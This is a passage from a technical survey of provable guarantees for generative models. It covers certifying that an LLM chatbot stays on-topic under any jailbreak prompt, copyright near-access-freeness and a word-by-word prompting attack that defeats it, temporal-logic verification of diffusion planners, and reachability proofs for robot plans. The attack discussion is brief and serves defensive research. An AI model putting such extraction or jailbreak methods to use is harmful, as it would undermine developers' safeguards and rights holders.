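Training the model to behave well doesn't remove the need for a bound. Wolf and colleagues proved in 2023, under a simplified theory of language models, that for every behaviour the model has a non-zero probability of showing, there is a prompt that can bring it out.

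### Bounding off-topic answers under every prompt

*Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) replaces the judge with a comparison of two probabilities. In its typical case, a company runs a medical chatbot on a general language model and doesn't want the chatbot to explain tax fraud, even if a user finds a jailbreak.

Let L(x | y) be the probability that the language model L answers prompt y with response x. The developer also trains a small model G, the guide, only on medical text. G assigns a probability G(x) to each response without seeing the prompt, so an attacker's prompt cannot influence G directly.

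The algorithm, called VALID, works as follows:

1. Draw a response x from L and count its tokens, N.
2. Release x if log₂(L(x | y)/G(x)) ≤ kN, where k is a threshold in bits per token.
3. Otherwise draw again, up to T tries in total, then abstain.

Suppose L gives each token of a response probability 0.1. If the response is medical, G might give each token 0.05, so the ratio is 2, or 1 bit per token. If the response is off-topic, G might give each token 0.01, so the ratio is 10, or 3.3 bits per token. A threshold of k = 2 releases the medical response and rejects the off-topic one.

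The proof takes only a few lines. Let M(x | y) be the probability that the whole system returns x. If x fails the test at prompt y, then M(x | y) = 0. If it passes, the test itself implies that L(x | y) ≤ 2ᵏᴺG(x), so each try returns x with at most this probability. Adding up T tries gives

M(x | y) ≤ T · 2ᵏᴺ · G(x).

The right-hand side does not depend on the prompt y, so the bound holds for every prompt, including any jailbreak. For a 10-token off-topic response in the example, with T = 1, the bound is 2²⁰ × 0.01¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹⁴.

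To get a particular response past VALID, an attacker must therefore find a prompt that makes L unlikely to produce it. A prompt such as "repeat after me", followed by the forbidden text, makes that text very likely under L, which raises the ratio and causes VALID to reject the response.

The bound can exceed 1, which makes it vacuous. If g is the guide's typical probability per token (the geometric mean), the bound with one try is (2ᵏg)ᴺ for a response of N tokens. With k = 2, the bound shrinks as the response gets longer if g is below 0.25, but exceeds 1 if g is higher. The developer wants a vacuous bound for medical responses, because the system should remain free to give them. For off-topic responses, a vacuous bound would provide no protection.

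### Results and refusal costs

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. The guides had between 34 and 184 million parameters, compared with 2 and 8 billion for the general models. For the medical chatbot, the off-topic examples came from a general question-answering dataset with the medical categories removed.

With k set so that the system rejected 10% of on-topic test responses, at least 95% of the off-topic test responses in each of the three domains had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰. In the medical test, the median bound was about 24 orders of magnitude below the probability that the original model gave the same response to an ordinary prompt.

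A guarantee for all the off-topic test responses is harder, because it depends on the response with the highest bound. In the medical test, the system had to reject about 15% of on-topic responses to bring every bound below 10⁻⁵ with a single try.

The table shows the effect on a medical benchmark. A question counts as correctly answered only if the general model chooses the right option and VALID would release the correct full-length answer.

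| Bound on every off-topic test response | Benchmark score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

These scores show that tightening the certificate makes VALID reject many more correct answers. They do not measure the quality of answers the system writes itself, because VALID was applied to reference answers from the dataset.

Allowing ten tries instead of one recovers some of them and weakens the bound by a factor of only 10, though a difficult request then takes up to ten times as much computation. The developer could avoid rejections altogether by using the guide as the chatbot, but Emde and colleagues found that the guide alone performed much worse than the combined system.

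The certificate is also limited because the guide evaluates the response without the prompt, so it cannot detect whether the response fits the prompt. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot for which "Once a year" is a normal response, so the system might release it to someone who asks how often to shower. They also expect the guide to fail to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. A medical chatbot could therefore stay on topic and still recommend a dangerous dose.

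### Bounds that add up to nothing

The certificate limits the probability of each off-topic response separately. A developer usually cares about the probability of getting any off-topic response, which can be much larger because there are many possible off-topic responses. Instructions for tax fraud, for example, can be phrased in many ways.

Emde and colleagues consider a chatbot that handles 10 requests per second, whose developer can tolerate one response per year from an off-topic test set. They recommend a bound of about 10⁻⁹. At about 315 million requests a year, this bound limits any one response to about 0.3 appearances a year, but the bounds for 1,000 such responses add up to 315.

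Summing the certificate over all forbidden responses with N tokens shows how fast the total grows:

P(any forbidden response of N tokens | y) ≤ T · 2ᵏᴺ · G(Fₙ),

where G(Fₙ) is the probability that the guide itself produces a forbidden response of this length. With k = 2 and one try, the factor 2ᵏᴺ is about a million for 10 tokens. To keep the total below 0.1%, the guide would have to produce forbidden 10-token responses less than once in a billion draws. For 100 tokens the factor is about 10⁶⁰, and no amount of testing could show that the guide's probability is small enough.

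The true total might be low, since these are only upper bounds, but the certificate doesn't prove that. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that the sum is intractable, partly because nobody can describe the forbidden set precisely, so they evaluate the bound on a finite list of responses. Their certificate therefore covers every prompt, but only for responses on the list. Tests on sampled prompts can cover any response that appears, though their results are only an average over prompts.

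A fixed threshold of K bits would give a much tighter bound on the total, with a factor of T · 2ᴷ for responses of any length. However, the ratio between the two models normally grows with every token. In the example, an on-topic response of 100 tokens has a ratio of 100 bits, so a threshold of 20 bits would reject it. Emde and colleagues scale the threshold with length to avoid such rejections, which is why the total bound is so weak.

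### Comparing a model with one that never saw the work

VALID adapts an idea from *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023), a paper on limiting how often a model reproduces a protected work from its training data. The paper's reference model receives the prompt but was not trained on the work.

For a protected work C, let safe(x | y) be the output probability of a model trained without C. In the strictest version of the definition, a model p is k-near access-free if, for every such work, every prompt y and every output x,

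p(x | y) ≤ 2ᵏ · safe(x | y).

Here k is a fixed number of bits for the whole output. Summing both sides over any set of outputs keeps the same factor, which avoids having to add up separate bounds. The probability of producing anything substantially similar to C is therefore at most 2ᵏ times its probability under the safe model. If the safe model reproduces a page by accident with probability 10⁻³⁰ and k = 10, the real model does so with probability at most about 10⁻²⁷.

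Training a separate safe model for every protected work would take far too much compute, so Vyas and colleagues split the training data into two halves and train a model on each, q₁ and q₂. If each work appears only once in the data, at least one of the two models was trained without it. They then define a model whose probabilities are proportional to the smaller of q₁(x | y) and q₂(x | y).

Suppose the two models each reproduce a different memorised work half the time and otherwise behave identically. Taking the smaller of their probabilities for each output removes both works, because for each work, one of the models never produces it. Only the shared outputs remain, and rescaling doubles their probabilities, so k = 1.

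Computing this combination is difficult for large models, so Vyas and colleagues also give a version based on rejection. It draws from a model trained on all the data and accepts an output only if its probability is at most 2ᵏ times its probability under each of q₁ and q₂. If a share ν(y) of draws passes, the bound has the factor 2ᵏ/ν(y), because rejection divides the probability of each accepted output by ν(y). A threshold that rejects half the draws adds one bit to the bound, and one that rejects 99.9% adds about ten.

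This makes the guarantee depend on the prompt. The models may disagree on the outputs for an unusual prompt, so that few draws pass. A limit of T tries, as in VALID, solves this by replacing 1/ν(y) with at most T, but it leads to some refusals.

The guarantee also fails if the reference model is not really safe. For example, a famous passage may appear in thousands of documents, so both halves of the data may contain it. Vyas and colleagues suggest removing near-duplicates or keeping similar works together, but expect these methods to be approximate in practice.

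The prompt itself can contain the protected text. If a user pastes in a poem and asks the model to print it, the safe model will print it too, so the inequality allows the real model to do the same. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable and compare it to pasting text into a word processor.

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) raises a more serious objection by proving that a near access-free model can still enable verbatim copying. Near access-freeness protects against a single prompt that is independent of the training data, but not against many prompts, or against one prompt that uses a work's ideas, which copyright does not protect.

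Suppose a user asks for an 80,000-word novel one word at a time, each time supplying the words so far, and the safe model guesses the next word correctly with probability 1/8. With k = 3, the definition allows the real model to give the correct word with probability 2³ × 1/8 = 1. The user can then get the whole novel in 80,000 prompts, even though every response meets the bound.

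## What do temporal-logic requirements add to the difficulty?

A verifier can prove "always avoid the wall" one time step at a time, because a path meets this requirement exactly when each of its points avoids the wall. "Eventually reach the goal" is harder to prove because different latents may produce paths that reach the goal at different times. Every path can then succeed even though there is no single time step when all of them are at the goal.

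### Different paths succeed at different times

Suppose a generator outputs x₁ = z at the first step and x₂ = −z at the second, for z between −1 and 1, and the output must exceed −0.1 at some step. Every z meets this requirement, because z and −z cannot both be negative. But interval propagation gives both outputs the range [−1, 1], which guarantees only that the larger one is at least −1, so the proof fails. Splitting the latent range at z = 0 makes the proof succeed, because x₁ is at least 0 in the upper half and x₂ is at least 0 in the lower half.

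In general, let vₜ(z) be the robustness value at step t. "Eventually" takes the best step for each latent, and the proof needs the worst latent. Bounding each step separately reverses the order and can only give a lower number:

min over z of (max over t of vₜ(z)) ≥ max over t of (min over z of vₜ(z)).

For "always", both operations are minima, so their order does not matter.

Linear bounds can do better, because the largest of several numbers is never below a weighted average of them. The average of x₁ and x₂ is 0 for every z, so a verifier that weights them equally proves the requirement without splitting. However, the same weights have to work for the whole box. Suppose a robot passes a charger at position 0, and the robot's position is z + 0.5 at step 1 and z − 0.5 at step 2. It must come within 0.6 metres of the charger at some step. For every z from −1 to 1, it does so with at least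 0.1 metres to spare, but at z = −1 only step 1 succeeds and at z = 1 only step 2 does. With the best fixed weights, the verifier proves a robustness of only −0.4. If it splits the box at z = 0, it proves the true value of 0.1.

A path with 24 steps may need as many as 24 groups of latents, one for each arrival time. If the robot must visit two goals in order, there are 276 possible pairs of arrival times, and with three goals there are 2,024 combinations. Each group may also have an awkward shape that takes many boxes to fill. The number of groups is much smaller if most paths arrive at about the same time, as they often do within a small latent box.

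A requirement whose only temporal operator is "always" can still contain an "or". The maze formula of Giacomarra and colleagues is an example, because a point avoids a rectangular wall by being to the left of it, to the right, above or below. If some latents in a box produce trajectories that are still beside the wall at step 10 and others produce ones already above it, the verifier again has to bound a maximum over these positions.

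"Until" combines both operators. The earlier robot, for example, must stay clear of walls until it is near its dock. Some latents may give trajectories that reach the dock at step 2 and are close to the wall at step 3, which the formula allows, while others give trajectories that reach the dock only at step 3. The proof has to split the latents by arrival time because no single step works for all of them: the second group hasn't arrived by step 2, and the first is too close to the wall at step 3.

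Pan, Fang and Ren (2026), in *Optimal Planning and Control under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, avoid this by replacing "A until B" with "always A and eventually B" over the same time interval. The two are not equivalent. The new formula rejects the dock path from the first section, which came too close to the wall only after reaching the dock. If the interval starts after time zero, it can also accept a path that violates "A until B", because it does not require A before the interval begins.

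### What happens between the time steps

A generator outputs a list of points, but a robot also has to be safe while it moves between them. In an example from Tumova and colleagues, a robot must stay within range of a wifi router, and one of its two routes briefly leaves that range. If this happens between two sampled points, the sampled path meets the requirement even though the robot's motion violates it.

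A common case is a path that cuts a corner. Suppose a wall fills the region where x > 0 and y < 0, with coordinates in metres. The points (−0.1, −0.4) and (0.4, 0.1) are each 0.1 metres from the wall, but the straight line between them passes through the wall for about 0.42 metres.

A speed limit makes it possible to rule this out. Let v be the robot's top speed, Δ the time between two consecutive points, and c₁ and c₂ the distances from these points to the nearest wall. If the robot touched a wall at time τ after the first point, it must have covered at least c₁ in time τ and at least c₂ in the remaining time:

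c₁ ≤ vτ and c₂ ≤ v(Δ − τ), so c₁ + c₂ ≤ vΔ.

The robot therefore cannot touch a wall if c₁ + c₂ is greater than vΔ. A clearance of more than vΔ/2 at every sampled point is enough. To keep a clearance of d at all times, the robot needs a clearance of d + vΔ/2 at every sampled point, because it is never more than Δ/2 in time from one.

For a robot moving at 1 metre per second with half a second between points, the extra margin is 0.25 metres. The dock robot would need 0.55 metres of clearance at each point to guarantee its required 0.3 metres throughout. This can rule out good plans. In a doorway 1 metre wide, no point has more than 0.5 metres of clearance, so the proof fails at any point inside it, even if the robot drives straight through the middle.

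Halving the time between points reduces the requirement to 0.425 metres, which the doorway allows. But the path then has twice as many points, so a diffusion model would need twice as many latent coordinates and verification would take far longer. If the robot is known to drive in straight lines, the verifier can replace vΔ with the actual distance between the points, which may be much smaller.

An "eventually" requirement needs no extra margin, because a robot with a sampled point inside the goal region has certainly been there. "Eventually stay in the goal for five seconds" needs a margin because it contains an "always" requirement that the robot be in the goal throughout those five seconds. Time limits can also fall between steps. With half-second steps, "within 2.3 seconds" should be tightened to "within 2 seconds", and "for 2.3 seconds" to "for 2.5 seconds". Pan and colleagues assume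 that tasks start and end at multiples of the sampling period.

### When the formula is part of the condition

A user may want to give the planner a new formula with each request. The formula then becomes part of the condition y, so a guarantee for every condition has to cover every formula.

Bound propagation can cover some of the variation between formulas. For example, the position of a goal is numeric, so a verifier can let it vary over an interval. But changing "and" to "or" changes the layers that represent the formula and requires a new proof. The number of possible structures grows exponentially with the length of the formula.

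Researchers have instead built planners that accept new formulas but come without proofs. *LTLDoG* (Feng, Luan and colleagues, 2024) steers an existing diffusion planner. At each denoising step, it estimates the finished path, computes a smoothed score for how well that path meets the formula, and moves the sample along the score's gradient. It uses linear temporal logic, which can express order but not numerical deadlines. For cases where the score has no usable gradient, a second version, LTLDoG-R, trains a network to predict the score from the noisy path and the formula.

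*TeLoGraF* (Meng and Fan, 2025) makes the formula an input to the generator. A graph neural network converts the formula, represented as a tree with one node for each operator or region, into a list of numbers. A flow-matching model, a close relative of a diffusion model, then generates a path from these numbers and the starting state. Meng and Fan trained it on formulas from four templates, such as visiting several goals in a fixed order.

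In *Logic-VLA*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) add a similar formula reader to a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. They used the model to control a simulated drone in warehouses. They trained it first on flights that satisfied a formula, then on pairs of similar flights of which only one satisfied it.

| Method and task | Success on training formulas | Success on unseen formulas | What counts as a success |
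|---|---|---|---|
| LTLDoG, direct score, large maze | 73.8% | 66.6% | The generated plan meets the formula |
| LTLDoG-R, large maze | 66.9% | 57.5% | The generated plan meets the formula |
| TeLoGraF, simulated car | 97% | 45% | The best of 1,024 plans meets the formula |
| Logic-VLA, new numbers in known structures | 82.0% | 74.8% | The flight meets the formula |
| Logic-VLA, new structures | 82.0% | 82.0% | The flight meets the formula |

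The rows are not directly comparable, because the formulas differ in difficulty. In the drone tests, a model that was not given the formula satisfied it in 50.0% of flights for the new numbers and 56.8% for the new structures. Logic-VLA outperformed this model by about 25 percentage points on each set of unseen formulas, compared with 41 on the training formulas. The LTLDoG rates are for plans only. When a simulated agent followed the plans for unseen formulas in the large maze, success fell to 24.9% for the direct score and 39.0% for LTLDoG-R.

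These rates are averages over the formulas that each team's program generated. Feng and colleagues claim only that their method generalises to formulas with the same template structure, and the new structures in the drone test came from just three templates. The planner also almost never succeeds on some formulas, which the averages don't show. For 55% of the unseen formulas in the car task, all 1,024 TeLoGraF plans failed. For any one of these formulas, 1,024 failures imply with 95% confidence that a single draw succeeds less than 0.3% of the time, so retrying would rarely help. Few of these formulas are probably impossible to satisfy, because the dataset pairs each formula with paths meant to satisfy it.

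A planner may also perform differently on two formulas with the same meaning. Meng and Fan repeated parts of the formulas they gave their planner, TeLoGraF, for example changing "A and B" to "A and B and B". The set of acceptable paths stayed the same, but success rates fell as they added repetitions. They state that TeLoGraF is neither sound nor complete.

### Using the formula to check the plan

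A program can check exactly whether a path satisfies any given formula, so a planner that releases only paths that pass this check is correct even for formulas it was not trained on.

*Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (Eappen, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses such a check when planning for groups of robots. Its method, DIFF-MA, guides a diffusion model trained on single robots and gives each robot its own formula. It draws eight candidate plans for the group at a time and computes their exact robustness values. Once a robot's plan passes, DIFF-MA keeps it and redraws the others, for up to 40 rounds.

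If a robot still has no acceptable plan after the last round, DIFF-MA returns the one with the highest robustness value, even if that value is negative. If it returned nothing instead, the check would guarantee that any plan it did return satisfied its formula, whatever the formula. But how often it would return nothing would still be uncertain, and Eappen and colleagues claim generalisation only when the goals lie inside the region covered by training.

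A refused formula may still be possible. Meng and Fan note that finding a path for an STL formula is NP-hard, and Tumova and colleagues add that for continuous signals the problem is generally undecidable, so no program can solve every case. A developer can still prove that particular formulas are possible by finding a path for each.

Checking a formula about positions also requires the right path, but some policies output only actions, such as motor commands. *Temporal Logic Guidance for Action-Only Diffusion Policies with World Models* (2026) uses a second network to predict the state after each action, so the method can compute the gradient of the formula's score with respect to the actions. But a positive score applies to the predicted path, which may differ from the real one.

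### Conformal bounds on the robustness value

Conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from held-out examples, can treat the robustness value of a whole path as a single score, so the allowed error doesn't have to be divided among the time steps. For a 99% guarantee on a 24-step path with a separate threshold for each step, Boole's inequality allows each threshold to fail only 0.042% of the time, which requires at least 2,399 held-out paths. A single threshold on the robustness value requires only 99. If the lowest robustness value among those paths is 0.2, a new path has a value of at least 0.2 with 99% probability, on average over starting conditions and sets of held-out paths.

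In 2023, Cairoli, Paoletti and Bortolussi made the bound depend on the system's current state. Their method predicts a range for the robustness value of a random system's future path, then uses held-out examples to adjust the range until it has the chosen coverage. PlanCP, published by Sun and colleagues the same year, applies conformal prediction to the paths themselves and puts a region around the path a diffusion model predicts.

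A region around the predicted path also bounds the robustness value. Suppose the real path stays within r metres of the predicted one at every step, and every predicate compares the distance to a wall or goal with a fixed limit. Each predicate value differs by at most r between the two paths. Taking minima and maxima cannot increase this difference, so the robustness values also differ by at most r. If the predicted path has a robustness value of 0.5 and r is 0.3, the real path has a value of at least 0.2.

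When the real path stays inside the region, this bound holds for every formula built from such predicates, so a developer can change the formula without collecting new examples. A threshold set directly on robustness values applies only to the formula, or mix of formulas, used to set it, but it can be tighter because it does not have to cover prediction errors that do not matter for that formula.

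All these guarantees are averages over the starting states in the held-out data. Predicting a separate range for each state makes the range more informative, but the stated probability is still an average.

Choosing among plans can invalidate the guarantee. If a planner generates 100 paths and selects the one with the highest predicted robustness value, it will tend to select a path whose predicted value is too high. The selected path is then not exchangeable with held-out paths collected without this selection. The developer should apply the same selection procedure when collecting the held-out examples.

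### Requirements without an end time

Generated paths are finite, but some temporal-logic requirements apply forever. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, give the example of a robot that must keep visiting two offices forever. A finite path can neither prove nor disprove that the robot will do this. For "never hit a wall", a finite path can show a violation but cannot show that the robot will comply forever.

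Evaluating a temporal-logic formula only up to the last step of a path can change its meaning. "Always eventually at the charger" means that the robot keeps coming back, while "eventually always at the charger" means that it arrives and stays. On a finite path, both require only that the robot is at the charger at the last step. The road-crossing formula of Giacomarra and colleagues has the "eventually always" form. If its evaluation stops at the end of the path, the left-turn part requires only that the vehicle finishes in the target area.

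A chain of short plans can meet a requirement that has no end time. Let S be a set of starting states, and suppose a verifier proves that, from every state in S, every path the sampler can draw avoids the walls and ends in S. The next plan then starts in S, so the same proof applies to it. By induction, the robot never hits a wall if it follows its plans exactly.

A plan's end state matters because the next plan starts from it. Suppose the generator is x = y + 0.5z, each output x becomes the next condition y, and x must stay in [−1, 1]. If the certified latent sets cover every y from −1 to 1, each output is also a certified start, so the chain can continue forever. If they cover only y from 0 to 1, the first plan may end at −0.5, which satisfies the requirement but leaves the robot with no certificate for its next plan.

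For a real robot, the starting state has to include everything that affects the next plan. A path can avoid a wall at every step and still end just in front of it at full speed. Giacomarra and colleagues condition their planners on a single earlier position, which does not include speed. Chaining plans for a fast vehicle would require adding speed to the condition, which adds coordinates to the space the verifier has to cover.

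Chaining is therefore difficult with certificates for single conditions. Certified guidance proves that all paths from one start are acceptable, but these paths end in many places, none of which has a certificate yet. The robot would have to stop after each plan while the verifier worked on the next one. Certificates for whole cells avoid this delay, as long as every possible end state lies in a certified cell.

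Some requirements need more than one type of plan. To keep visiting two offices forever, the robot can alternate between two starting sets, S₁ and S₂. Every plan from S₁ must visit the first office and end in S₂, and every plan from S₂ must visit the second office and end in S₁. Two certificates over finite paths then prove that the robot will keep visiting both offices forever.

The robot also has to keep track of which office comes next. Manganaris and colleagues describe Büchi automata, simple machines that can record this progress by changing state as the robot reaches each office. A behaviour meets the requirement if the automaton returns to a chosen state infinitely often. When plans are chained, the automaton's state becomes part of the condition.

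Logic-VLA chooses new actions every 40 steps, or about every four seconds. According to Wang and colleagues, the model receives the current images, the instruction and the formula. These inputs do not record how much time has passed or which regions the drone has already visited, so the model may lack information it needs to finish a multi-stage task.

Pan and colleagues split long tasks with deadlines into shorter ones along the timeline, then join the solutions, but they do not split patrol tasks or reach-and-stay tasks. Their planner starts from one known position and has to find only one sequence of waypoints that fits together, whereas a chain of generated plans has to fit together for every path the generator may sample.

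Small failure probabilities also add up over a chain of plans. If each plan succeeds with probability at least 0.99 from every state in S, the guaranteed probability that 100 plans in a row succeed is 37%, and for 1,000 plans it is about 0.004%. An endless requirement therefore needs plans that succeed with probability 1, or a safe fallback such as stopping. A guarantee that holds only on average over starting states is weaker still, because each plan starts where the previous one ended. A planner tested on starts spread evenly across a lane may usually finish near the lane's edge, where its failure rate could be much higher.

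## Does a certified plan make the system that follows it safe?

A certificate for a generated plan shows only that a list of positions meets the specification. The robot's actual motion also depends on its motors, its controller and disturbances such as wind, so proving that the motion is safe requires a separate proof based on a mathematical model of the robot. Whether the real robot is safe then depends on how well the model matches the world, which a proof about the model cannot show.

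### Plans that a robot cannot follow

Suppose a robot is moving at 4 metres per second towards a wall 3 metres away, and braking can reduce its speed by at most 2 metres per second each second. It needs 4²/(2 × 2) = 4 metres to stop. A verifier that checks only positions can correctly certify that a path ending 1 metre short of the wall is collision-free, but the robot cannot stop in time to follow that path and will hit the wall at 2 metres per second even if it brakes fully from the start.

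Planners that do not receive the robot's speed, such as those of Giacomarra and colleagues, cannot rule this out. Barrier methods such as SafeDiffuser and SafeFlow have a similar limit because they correct samples or waypoints, as *Latent Barrier Steering* points out. A planner could instead generate motor commands, which a robot can always execute if they stay within its motors' limits, but Nath and colleagues note that command sequences change abruptly and that generative planners predict them poorly.

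Generative policies also commonly execute only the first part of each plan before replanning from new observations, according to *Task Convergent Flow Matching for Generative Robotics* (2026). The robot may therefore fail a requirement such as "eventually reach the goal" even if every plan meets it. For example, if every plan reaches the goal at step 20 but the robot replans after step 8, it may never arrive.

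### Proving the motion instead of the plan

A controller that corrects errors along the way makes the robot's motion much easier to bound. Suppose a robot moves along a line, and let eₖ be its distance from the planned position at step k. At each step the controller removes half the error, and wind adds a push wₖ of at most 0.1 metres in either direction:

eₖ₊₁ = 0.5eₖ + wₖ.

If the error starts at 0.4 metres or less, it is at most 0.3 metres after one step and 0.25 after two, and this bound approaches 0.2 as the steps continue. A plan that stays more than 0.4 metres from every wall therefore keeps the robot clear of walls at every step, for every start in this range and every sequence of pushes. Without the correction, the error could reach 10.4 metres after 100 steps.

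The robot's reachable set at a given step is the set of states it could be in. Computing this set does not involve the network that generated the plan, because the planned positions are fixed numbers. *Planning to Stop* (2026) cites two earlier systems for planning with certified tracking, funnel libraries (2017) and FaSTrack (2021).

In September 2025, Nath and colleagues applied the idea to generative planners in a method called SaGe-MP. These planners often have millions of parameters, while the verification tools they used can handle controllers of only a few hundred neurons. The method works as follows:

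1. Sample a plan from the generative planner, and discard it if it hits an obstacle or misses the goal.
2. Have a small neural network, the tracking controller, follow the plan. Its inputs are the differences between the robot's current state and the next few points of the plan, and its output is a motor command.
3. Combine the controller and the robot's equations of motion over all the plan's time steps, usually 100, into one computation. Use auto_LiRPA to bound the robot's state at every step, for every start in a box and every sequence of disturbances within stated limits.
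4. If all the resulting state boxes avoid the obstacles and the last one lies inside the goal region, store the plan and its boxes in a library.
5. At run time, sample a fresh plan, find the stored plan closest to it, and have the controller track the stored plan.

Each robot has one controller that tracks all its plans. The controller has at most 100 neurons, with two hidden layers of 8 neurons each in most of the experiments. Larger controllers tracked plans more accurately, but their computed reachable sets were much looser. When Nath and colleagues tried to verify a planner with three hidden layers of 256 neurons each directly, the computed sets grew without limit while the simulated paths stayed close together.

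The robot uses the fresh plan in step 5 only to choose among proven plans, so it behaves like the original planner without relying on that planner for safety. Suppose the planner has a 5% chance of drawing a plan close to a particular safe one. After 59 draws, the library contains such a plan with probability 95%, provided that every plan that close also passes verification. Nath and colleagues use this argument to show that the robot's motion approaches the motion it would have had if it tracked the fresh plan itself. Their theorem assumes no disturbances.

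If the plans in a library have different start boxes, the robot must choose only among plans whose box contains its current state, because the closest plan's proof may cover a different box. The paper's run-time algorithm selects by distance alone, which is sufficient only if all the plans share the same start box.

### How much safer were the certified plans?

Nath and colleagues compared three ways of using the same planners. In the first, the robot executes the planner's output without feedback. In the second, it tracks each sampled plan with the small controller. In the third, it tracks only certified plans.

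| Planner and simulated robot | Sampled plans | Safe without feedback | Safe with tracking | Safe with certified plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, planar quadcopter | 126 | 78.5% | 94.4% | 100% |
| Flow matching, planar quadcopter | 108 | 68.5% | 81.5% | 100% |
| Vision-language model, wheeled robot | 50 | not reported | 16% | 100% |

(The paper's text gives the 16% for tracked plans, but a figure caption describes it as the result of executing the model's plans directly.)

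Tracking helps because the controller turns a path the robot cannot follow exactly into a nearby motion it can follow. The controller cannot repair a plan that runs through an obstacle. The 100% in the last column follows from the proofs and from discarding every plan that failed them. Nath and colleagues do not report how many plans they discarded, but if only 16% of the vision-language model's plans were safe when tracked, at most about 16% could have passed.

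They also tested a learned barrier function, a network trained to override the controller's commands when they look unsafe. With it, a wheeled robot stayed safe in only 46.4% of 1,000 runs. They attribute this to training, which usually enforces the barrier condition only at sampled states, so the condition may fail between those states.

In another test, Nath and colleagues ran a million random simulations of a planar quadcopter following one plan past an obstacle, and only seven ended in a collision. A developer who ran 10,000 simulations would have had a 93% chance of seeing none. With one reachability computation, the plan was denied a certificate because the computed set overlapped the obstacle. The seven simulated collisions proved that a collision was possible, but the overlap alone gives only the verdict "unknown", because the computed set is larger than the true one. Nath and colleagues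 therefore go too far when they say the overlap certifies that a collision is possible.

If seven collisions in a million flights is acceptable, the simulations may be more useful than the failed proof. But the simulated collision rate is reliable only if real disturbances follow the same distribution as the simulated ones, whereas reachability analysis requires only bounds on the disturbances.

### What one proof costs and covers

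Verifying a plan for the wheeled robot took 101 seconds with the known equations of motion and 52 seconds with a neural network trained to imitate them. For the planar quadcopter, the averages were 123 and 60 seconds. Verifying a plan for a quadcopter moving in three dimensions, whose state has 12 coordinates, took 2,153 seconds, or about 36 minutes. At that rate, verifying 100 plans one after another before the robot starts work would take about 60 hours.

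The start boxes were small in some directions and had no width in others. The three-dimensional quadcopter could start up to 0.1 metres from its nominal position along each axis, but the other nine coordinates, which describe its tilt, velocity and rotation, had to match their nominal values exactly. The proof therefore does not cover a quadcopter that starts with a slight sideways drift, even at the nominal position.

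A single plan cannot cover a large set of start states, because the computed reachable set grows too large. Nath and colleagues therefore divide the start states into cells, sample a plan from the centre of each cell, and compute one reachable set that covers every start in the cell. At run time, the robot finds the cell that contains its state and tracks that cell's plan. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of coordinates, as it does when a generator is verified directly.

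But unlike a grid of certificates for the generator itself, these cells leave no gaps between tested conditions. The generator runs only at the centre of each cell, and every robot that starts in the cell tracks the resulting plan.

The stored reachable sets also remain valid when obstacles move, because they depend only on the plan, the controller and the robot. To check a new map, the robot tests which stored boxes overlap the new obstacles. In one experiment with the planar quadcopter, checking the whole library took 0.12 seconds.

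*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning* (Shen and Chou, 2026) computes reachable sets fast enough to use while the robot is replanning. Their method runs many computations in parallel on a graphics processor and scores each candidate plan partly by its reachable set. A plan could score well overall even if its reachable set touches an obstacle, so a planner that needs a guarantee has to reject such plans outright.

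### The instruction stays outside the proof

In a hardware demonstration, Nath and colleagues gave the vision-language model Gemini 2.5 Pro a picture of a scene containing food and asked for a path over the burger that avoided every other food or drink item. The model returned a list of waypoints, and verification started from that list. A proof that the robot will pass over the region marked as the burger therefore does not establish that the region contains a burger.

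This limitation comes from fixing each plan in advance. The proof covers a range of start states, but the image and the instruction are fixed because the plan is generated from them before verification begins. If a user changes "over the burger" to "around the burger", the newly generated plan will change, but the closest stored plan may still be one made for the old instruction. Each instruction therefore needs its own library of plans, or at least a check that the selected plan carries out the new instruction.

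*A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) says that checking a vision-language model's decisions is a major hurdle. The checker would have to translate vague safety rules into precise logic, and it could itself interpret the scene incorrectly.

### A generator in place of the camera

Many robots choose each action directly from a camera image, so they have no plan set in advance. Verifying such a robot requires knowing which images the camera could produce in each state. This set is hard to define. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) points out that not every array of pixel values is a valid picture of the real world. The paper instead searches for failures in a simulator, which can reveal unsafe starting states but cannot prove that the remaining ones are safe.

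Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, replaced the camera with a conditional GAN. Their controller steers a taxiing aircraft using images from a camera on its wing. The GAN's condition y is the aircraft's sideways position and heading, and its latent input z has two numbers, which stand for everything else that changes the picture, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. The proof has four steps:

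1. Train the GAN on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, each labelled with the aircraft's position and heading.
2. Connect the GAN's output to the controller's input. The combined network has four inputs instead of the image's 128 pixels.
3. Divide the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, bound the steering angle over every state in the cell and every permitted latent.
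4. Use these bounds to find every cell the aircraft could reach next, and repeat.

They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it if its initial heading error is reasonably small. If that error is below 10 degrees, the aircraft also gets close to the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there. The verifier could not decide some cells near the runway's edge where the aircraft points outwards. From those states, the aircraft probably does not have enough room to turn.

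All of this holds only for images the GAN can produce. The training images came from a 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway, and Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work. If the real camera shows glare that the GAN cannot produce, the controller may steer in a way that the proof does not cover.

The proof does not cover every image the GAN can generate. Katz and colleagues found that latents near the edge of their range often produced images with visible defects, so they reduced the range of each latent from [−1, 1] to [−0.8, 0.8]. Both latents were uniformly distributed, so the proof covers 64% of their probability distribution.

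The researchers estimated what the GAN misses by computing the distance from each training image to the closest image the GAN can produce. An alternative version of the generator did much worse on this measure, apparently because it drew only the gaps between centre-line dashes. A proof using that version would have left out most views of a dash. The measure doesn't test whether the GAN can produce images unlike those in the training set.

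### Tighter proofs about generated images

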